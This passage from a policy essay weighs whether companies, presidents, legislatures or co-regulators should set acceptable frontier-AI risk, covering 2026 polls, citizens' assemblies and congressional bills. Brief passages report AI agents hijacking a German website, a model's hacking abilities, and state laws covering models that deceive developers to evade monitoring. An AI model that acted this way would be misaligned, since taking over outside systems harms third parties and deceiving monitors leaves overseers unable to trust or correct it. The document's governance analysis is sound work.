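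A company can get varied advice from critics and the public, but its executives choose which criticisms to act on. A president has intelligence agencies and government scientists, and may know far more about the danger than most legislators, but secrecy prevents others from finding what those experts missed. Critics could see that Order 14409 leaves out biology because the order was public, but they cannot check the confidential framework for similar gaps.

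### Giving reasons that others can assess

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask for something else in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They want people in power to justify their decisions to those who have to live with them:

1. A rule on testing imposes burdens whichever way it goes, either on developers who must wait or on people who bear the risk of an early release.
2. People who regard one another as free and equal owe each other reasons for such burdens that the others can understand and assess.
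3. To assess a reason, people have to hear it, see the main evidence and be able to reply.
4. Therefore, officials should justify their decisions in public, answer for them and stay open to changing them.

Legislators who propose a bill usually have to defend it against colleagues who want it to fail. Companies may also give good reasons for their decisions. Anthropic published its argument for dropping its commitment to pause, but it had no duty to answer people who rejected that argument. The government's June letter to Anthropic offered even less to assess.

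A legislator can still vote to please a donor and give a respectable reason afterwards. Lobbyists also write much of what legislators read. Khan warns that if policymakers merely ratify companies' proposals, they will not meet the spirit of a democratic process, and she urges them to build their own capacity to write policy. Her example is OpenAI's blueprint, which defines safety narrowly around catastrophic risks. Those risks carry the worst harm, but the definition leaves out privacy, fraud and job losses, which drive most AI regulation and cost a company more to deal with.

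Political spending doesn't always succeed. Republican Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million from AI interests and lost her seat in November, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Her opponent ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline". One defeat cannot show how much influence the industry has over bills that voters never hear about, including most technical amendments to an AI safety law.

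Gutmann and Thompson accept secrecy when officials can publicly justify the secrecy itself. By that standard, the NSA could keep its test questions secret, but the government would still have to publish the rules of the review.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about AI in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He holds that people who use computational systems to govern others must justify what they use their power for, how they use it and why they are the ones entitled to hold it. They owe this explanation to the whole political community, including people a particular decision did not affect. A developer that publishes a careful safety case may explain its use of power well without explaining why its own executives should decide how much risk everyone else bears.

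### Freedom from other people's discretion

The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), compares citizens at the mercy of an unchecked power to a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is unfree because he could do so whenever he wanted. Extended to AI risk, Pettit's view gives this argument:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere with their lives at will, even if that person chooses not to.
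2. Someone who can expose others to a serious risk at will has this kind of power over them.
3. A law removes it if the law limits that person's discretion, and if those who live under the law share control over it and can challenge how officials apply it.
4. Therefore, the acceptable level of risk should depend on such a law, instead of on the goodwill of a company or a president.

Self-regulation leaves the public dependent on a company's leaders even when the results are good. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 may have made people safer, but they had no way to insist on it. An executive order moves much of the discretion to the president, who can relax the rule for a friendly company, tighten it for a hostile one or revoke it. That should worry developers and their customers as much as the public, since no court ruled on the June export controls.

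Extending the argument to risk is controversial, because a small chance of disaster doesn't force anyone to do anything, and people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive. But drivers obey speed limits they didn't set and can lose their licences. An AI developer that sets its own limit has much more discretion than a driver does, and the risk it controls is much larger.

A statute can still fail Pettit's condition. California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so their laws leave the companies' discretion on that question largely intact. A legislature that gave an agency broad power without standards would create a similar problem inside the government. Majorities can also treat minorities badly, so Pettit wants courts and other channels where people can contest laws after they pass.

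### What the public thinks before deliberating

Americans broadly want more regulation of AI. In a May 2026 poll of registered voters, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government rules. Americans also support measures like the testing rule. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of both parties in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts favour a federal AI agency.

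They have much less confidence in the people who would write those rules. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters thought the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. In a September survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Most Americans also distrust the companies' efforts, so their distrust of Congress doesn't imply that they would rather leave the decision to companies.

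These answers are raw opinion, since most respondents had not studied a bill, heard the arguments against it or considered what it would cost. They were also worried about several different things. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll feared AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, while 84% saw it as a threat to American workers. A politician could respond to the more common worry, about workers, with a retraining programme that would do nothing about biological weapons.

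The midterm elections are even harder to interpret. AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and Lau and colleagues read a similar exit poll as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures related to data centres, and opponents won all but two. But the main worry about data centres was electricity prices, and voting against a data centre for that reason doesn't express a view on pre-release testing.

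Even data centres were the most important issue facing the country for only 3% of voters in an NBC poll in October. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favouring rapid AI adoption, but this means little without the share among those who won. The election gave the new Congress the authority to pass an AI safety law, but it is weak evidence that voters want a particular one.

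### What people think after deliberating

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. Organisers usually recruit a varied group partly by lot, give its members balanced information and access to experts, and have them discuss the subject in small groups. Members of a citizens' assembly then write recommendations, while participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions before and after deliberating.

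A comparison group is important in a deliberative poll because participants may change their minds for other reasons, such as a news story they would have seen anyway. If support for a rule rises from 60% to 70% among participants, and from 60% to 66% among similar people who did not take part, deliberation accounts for only 4 of the 10 points. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used a comparison group in its analysis of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI Act, with comparison groups of 273 and 67 people.

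Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people drawn by lot met on three weekends between February and April and agreed on nine messages. The Belgian presidency lists them in its report *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The panel accepted that a few powerful companies could develop AI quickly, but warned that monopolies could endanger democracy if those companies rejected European values or blocked services and information. It also asked politicians to act on its work. By then negotiators had finished the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, so the panel came too late to influence it.

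The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) provides the clearest figures, from French-speaking Switzerland. Organisers first wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey. Of these, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities. 31% thought the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI and 6% thought companies should, while 27% did not know. Respondents gave these opinions before any deliberation, and about 90% of the people contacted did not answer the survey.

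Forty of the respondents then met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and more help for people changing careers. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. Their proposals are broadly consistent with the survey results. But the survey measured attitudes and the assembly wrote policies, so nobody can calculate how much the discussion changed people's minds.

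The Swiss organisers reported that people on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) made up 11.2% of survey respondents but only 6.8% of those willing to give up four days. They weighted the draw, which raised the figure to 8.1% in the final assembly. Self-selection is a larger problem in open consultations. California invited every resident to contribute to an online programme in 2026, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists holding AI companies accountable for harm among the most popular themes. People who care enough to join may hold stronger views than those who don't.

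Companies sponsor deliberation too. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. Its partners included Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Participants preferred agents to do low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. Deliberation therefore doesn't simply make people more hostile to AI. But the forum was about how companies should design their products, and the partners were free to ignore the answers.

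Public bodies can give an assembly a clearer route to a decision. A randomly selected assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, drew up guidelines for the local government's use of AI and presented them to the county council in July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026). Elected councillors can then adopt the advice and be held accountable for doing so. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly, which could revisit its advice as the technology changed.

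*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) goes much further and proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and developers. The assembly would help with the race between companies, and with the race between the United States and China that companies cite as a reason not to slow down. Outside evaluators cannot reassure a developer's rivals when the developer hires them and sets the limits they judge it against, but Landemore and Tang think a more credible witness could.

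Whether their proposal would work depends on the developers' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company earned 8 by cutting its safety spending while its rival kept its word, but only 6 if both kept their word. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. If the risk of disaster lowers the value of that lead from 8 to 5, a company does better to hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. Reliable information from an independent assembly could then be enough. If even one company still values the lead at 8, however, the assembly could expose that company but could not stop it.

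## Can legislatures act quickly and competently enough?

A legislature could stop a developer that broke an agreed slowdown, but only if the law was in force before the developer did something irreversible. Critics of legislation doubt that the law would take effect in time, and they doubt that legislators understand AI well enough to write good rules.

### The case against relying on legislatures

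David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A legislator writing rules for language models in 2019 would probably have worried about fake news and overlooked agents that break into other companies' systems. A legislator who waits until hospitals and banks run on such agents will face opposition from them as well as from the developers. Companies face the same problem, but they can correct their mistakes sooner.

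Expertise is also scarce in Congress. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, writes that he has spent four years learning about AI and is "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same". In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. Legislators can leave the details to an agency, but the agency needs experts too. Khan points out that a federal check before release would restrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

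The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that only the executive has the information and speed to respond to an emergency. In their account, legislators learn of the danger late and cannot agree on details, so they grant officials broad powers, and judges, who know even less, defer to those officials. Their main examples are the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They think this is unavoidable in a modern state, and that public opinion and elections restrain presidents better than statutes do.

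An AI emergency could fit their argument well. If someone stole a model and used it to attack power grids, officials might have only hours to respond, and Congress might not be in session. When Reuters revealed on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website, the Senate was in recess for another ten days.

The 2008 crisis only partly supports Posner and Vermeule. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for power to spend $700 billion on troubled assets. Congress passed a law 13 days later, after the House had voted down an earlier version. Legislators gave officials broad power, as Posner and Vermeule predict, but also added an inspector general and an oversight panel, which the Treasury had not requested. So a legislature can act within two weeks and still improve on the executive's proposal.

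However, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve already employed thousands of people who understood banks. A law passed two weeks after an AI disaster would have far fewer experts to carry it out. Posner and Vermeule's faith in public opinion is also harder to justify for AI when the rules are secret, because voters can't judge how well officials apply a framework that the White House won't publish.

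### How much AI changes during one bill

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates how fast AI is advancing. It uses a measure called the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In November 2026 the paper reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

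If that rate continues, the time horizon after *t* months will be 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long. In the time it takes to pass a 12-month bill, it would grow about tenfold, from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks. During an 18-month start-up period, it would grow 32-fold. If one followed the other, the horizon would grow about 320-fold over the 30 months, and models could do tasks that take a person more than four years of full-time work.

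The table also shows a slower rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of around seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its original tasks.

| Period | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| An 18-month start-up period | 18 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
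| A 12-month bill followed by that start-up period | 30 | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 1,800-fold | 48-fold |

The EU's figure in the faster column is for a future law that takes as long as the AI Act did, because AI was improving more slowly when the EU was writing the Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the duties on frontier models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California was much quicker. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, although the state had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047.

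A model with a time horizon ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, and we can infer little about biology from this measure. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

Some rules can stay useful even as models improve quickly. A duty to report stolen model weights within 72 hours would make as much sense for a much stronger model, whereas a list of specific tests might be useless within a year. Most of the state laws' requirements are more like the reporting duty, which is one reason California could pass its law fairly quickly.

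The EU's AI Act shows that legislating slowly is dangerous but can also help. The Commission's original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, luckily while the text could still be changed, and the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to CSIS. If the EU had finished in a year, it would have passed a law with no rules for frontier models and then had to amend it.

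By the same arithmetic, if a legislature spends a year deciding whether to begin, models' time horizons will be about ten times as long when it does. Shortening an 18-month start-up period to six months would save as much time as passing the bill a year sooner, and may be easier because it does not require an earlier majority.

### What Congress did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the most prominent AI proposal in Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put this moratorium into a budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. A Senate rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee tried to get round this by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of some federal broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes,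 but the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill.

The Great American AI Act, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, offered federal rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the most useful account of it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

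The 269-page draft would have given the federal testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. It would also have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, unlike the state laws, the draft would have required developers to report incidents even if no one had been hurt. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which the state laws cover.

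Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part as the FRONTIER Act, with two more cosponsors from each party. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that its stricter duties depended on how much a developer had spent on AI over the previous three years. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales could therefore face those duties, even though it might fall below the revenue thresholds in the state laws. The bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

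*Congress moves at tech pace* says that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The later stages were slower. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, counted about eight session weeks left that year for the Senate and six for the House. Legislators also had a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns to deal with.

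Opposition from political leaders was an obstacle to AI legislation, as was the full calendar. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, on AI companies: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Leaders who hold these views can keep a bill from a vote even if its sponsors understand AI well. The delay in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence of unwillingness than of incompetence.

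On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to speed up his AI bill by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a member objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

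Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. That last complaint was easy to raise because the request was for an immediate vote on a bill that didn't yet have a number. Cruz said he was working on another bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but its sponsors had not released the text.

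*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills rely on independent organisations to examine models.

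The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model did unintended harm to outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They say the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

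| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on state laws | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None for developers | Suspended most state AI laws for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Displaced laws on AI development for three years | Its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
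| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a power to suspend models | Displaced rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | No floor vote; revised by Trahan |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Binding standards and access 45 days before release | Did not satisfy Cruz, who wanted it to address them | Blocked by Cruz |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place | No vote |
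| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Government testing, binding standards and liability | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Just introduced |

Several narrower bills have not become law either. One from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. Another bipartisan bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require powerful models to have an off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The office of Congressman George Whitesides says the bill responds to a statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work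 on tools for pacing automated AI research.

### How preemption became the price of a deal

Republicans and much of the industry wanted one national standard, but most Democrats would give up state laws only for strong federal rules. The Great American AI Act proposed such a trade, combining a federal framework with preemption of state laws. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the framework was the best anyone had proposed, but that the bill as a whole would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws too broadly.

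The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock expected judges to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft would probably have displaced a state law that a developer could obey only by changing how it trained a model, even if the law was about how people used the model. It would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Supporters of such laws had no reason to trade them for better rules on biological weapons.

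Bullock was even more concerned about laws that states had not yet passed. States had found it much easier than Congress to regulate frontier AI, so a federal statute could keep the modest rules of 2026 in force while models became more dangerous. If Congress then took three years to agree on stronger rules, no state could pass its own in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act proposed a narrower bargain. According to the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats still found its preemption unacceptable, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Beyer and Jacobs both disliked the bill for this reason.

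By December, none of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats had less reason to compromise once they expected to win the midterms, and the summer's incidents had made weak federal rules harder to defend.

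Preemption will probably return when sponsors start looking for Republican votes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in October that there would be no compromise unless Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took it seriously. If preemption does return, a clause that overrides state duties only where the federal law imposes equal or stronger ones would harm the public much less than the June draft. Bullock would accept roughly that trade.

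### Lobbying and campaign money

Opponents of a bill can stop it by defeating it at any one stage. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate, negotiations between the two chambers and the president, and has a 70% chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An opponent who lowers the chance at just one stage from 70% to 35% halves the bill's chance of becoming law. Lobbyists can therefore greatly reduce a bill's chances by persuading one committee chair to delay it.

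Campaign donors can influence who sits on those committees. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic may believe in those safeguards, but it also gains if the law makes its rivals pay for precautions it already takes.

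Safety campaigners pressure legislators too, including those who share some of their aims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an advocacy group's advertising campaign aimed at Trahan over the June draft. The campaign may have helped narrow the preemption clause, but legislators could also learn from it that compromise brings attacks from both sides. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed what groups spent in 2026.

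Since June 2026, a developer that blocks a bill may face an unpublished review and another export-control letter, whereas before it would have been left alone. Developers therefore have more reason to want a statute, although they can still lobby to weaken it.

### What the November elections changed

Johnson and Cruz did more than anyone else to keep AI bills from a vote in 2026. Johnson will lose control of the House agenda in January 2027, when Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker. Cantwell, whose October framework calls for constant oversight of frontier models by the government and independent experts, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Even then, Cruz or any other senator can still refuse unanimous consent.

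The new majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans even if they all agree. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers, which on the results so far means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Among Republicans, Hawley has called for mandatory testing before release and Maloy is backing the SAFE AI Act in the House, but overriding a veto would take many more.

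Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They can reuse the 2026 drafts, which will save the new Congress months of work. If a bill then took 12 months to pass, until the end of 2027, and had the same start-up period as the SAFE AI Act, most of its duties would begin in mid-2029.

States may pass frontier AI laws before Congress does. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass laws that differ from one another, developers will want a national standard more than they did in 2026, and Democrats could demand stronger federal duties in exchange for supporting one.

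### Writing laws that can keep up

Collingridge answered his own dilemma by favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Legislators can do this by putting lasting duties in the statute and leaving technical details to an agency. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act because he thought its independent verifiers could adapt where fixed rules could not. AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", he said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The June draft would similarly have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. Officials could then have rejected a framework that covered every required heading but committed the company to almost nothing.

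Delegation works best when the statute leaves room to adapt the tests but defines the agency's powers exactly. Bullock found that the June draft let auditors judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate but did not clearly specify the consequences if they were inadequate. CAISI might try to fill that gap with a rule, but courts have become less willing to let agencies read large powers into general language. Congress can avoid the problem with one clear sentence letting the agency order a fix or stop a release.

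An agency can also be slow, or led by someone who doesn't want to use its powers. Bullock noted in July that Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. A statute can limit this risk by setting deadlines and taking effect in stages. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it. A federal law could require incident reports and government access to models just as quickly, and give officials longer to write technical standards. Congress could also pay for more testers before it agrees on the law's other provisions. Bullock argues that expertise takes years to build, so the government should start before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

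Expiry dates are another way to correct mistakes, because they make legislators revisit a law. But a useful law can also lapse if a divided Congress fails to renew it. In autumn 2025, a ten-year-old statute that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks because Congress had not renewed it on time. If preemption in an AI law expired after three years, companies that wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas the public would have to do so if the safety duties expired. Congress could therefore put an expiry date on preemption and on particular computing thresholds, while making the basic duties permanent.

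Emergency powers set in advance are the best reply to Posner and Vermeule. Legislators can't manage a fast-moving crisis, but they can decide beforehand who may act and under what conditions. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, without waiting 18 months for the other measures. Such a power would have given officials in June 2026 a clearer legal basis than export controls. A well-drafted one would also have protected Anthropic and its customers, for example by requiring a serious and immediate danger, written reasons within days, quick court review and an end date that officials could not extend themselves.

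The end date needs care because governments tend to keep emergency powers. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end old emergencies, but the act let presidents renew new ones every year. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. An order halting an AI model should instead lapse after a few weeks unless a judge or Congress approves an extension.

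## Can the routes be combined?

An emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it combines two routes, since Congress would create the power and the executive would use it. A statute can also let companies write the detailed rules, or require them to hire licensed private firms to check their work. These combinations can be quicker and better informed than a statute alone, but only if a public authority can reject weak rules and developers don't control the people who check them.

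### Rules that companies write and an authority enforces

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the best-known version of co-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). For frontier AI, it would work roughly like this:

1. A statute makes each developer write its own rules for preventing catastrophic harm.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back. It might reject a promise to test for help with biological weapons if the developer hadn't said which result would stop a release.
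3. The developer's compliance staff check that colleagues follow the approved rules, and must report breaches to the regulator.
4. The regulator checks the compliance staff, and punishes a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law.

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the penalties as a pyramid. The regulator first tries to persuade the company to fix the problem, then sends a warning, and then moves through civil penalties and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator eases off. They argue that a regulator with severe penalties in reserve can be friendly most of the time, because companies know what will follow if they refuse to cooperate. The nuclear industry's private inspectors relied on this threat when the federal regulator backed them.

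The American state laws include only part of this design. Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework first. The pyramid also has only two levels of penalty, so a developer that can afford both has little to fear from a third breach.

A pyramid also assumes that early failures are survivable. That is reasonable for a late report, but a regulator that responds to the release of a dangerous model with only a warning letter may not get the chance to escalate. For the few breaches that could cause irreversible harm, such as publishing a model's weights before finishing the promised tests, the statute should let the regulator start near the top of the pyramid.

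Regulators may also approve whatever the companies tell them is normal, because the companies know more. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator and letting it take part in the negotiations. This would be harder for AI than for factory safety, since some of the information could help an attacker. The group's members would need security clearances, which might prevent them from telling the public about their concerns.

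### How the EU Code of Practice works

The EU wrote one set of detailed rules, the Code of Practice, for the whole industry instead of approving each company's rules separately. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 and, with the member states, judged it an adequate way to meet the AI Act's duties.

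A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it also sends the office a report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The office then supervises the developer mainly by checking whether it follows the Code. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act.

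Signing gives a developer more certainty about what officials expect, and the Commission has warned that developers that don't sign may face more requests for information. These incentives are fairly mild. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright.

Following the Code also does not guarantee that a company complies with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a company meeting an official European technical standard complies with the duties the standard covers, but this presumption does not extend to the Code. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had done too little. That uncertainty is useful, because otherwise a mistake in the Code would become a mistake in the law until somebody rewrote it.

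### Licensed private verification

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that private firms regulate AI developers under government oversight. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license firms that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

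This idea shaped the American proposals for independent verification organisations. The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have the federal testing centre, CAISI, license them. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use, how it would keep them up to date and how it would make sure developers fixed problems. CAISI would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

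The draft defines a model as "safe enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone has to decide how many cures for disease would justify a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, and people who accept the same scientific evidence may disagree about that. Unless CAISI settles the question in its rules, the verifier, a private firm, will decide for everyone. Congress could avoid this by setting the acceptable level of risk itself, or by requiring CAISI to do so after public comment.

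The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have divided developers into tiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that a developer would need a licensed verifier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and, every six months, send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need only an auditor to confirm that it followed its own framework.

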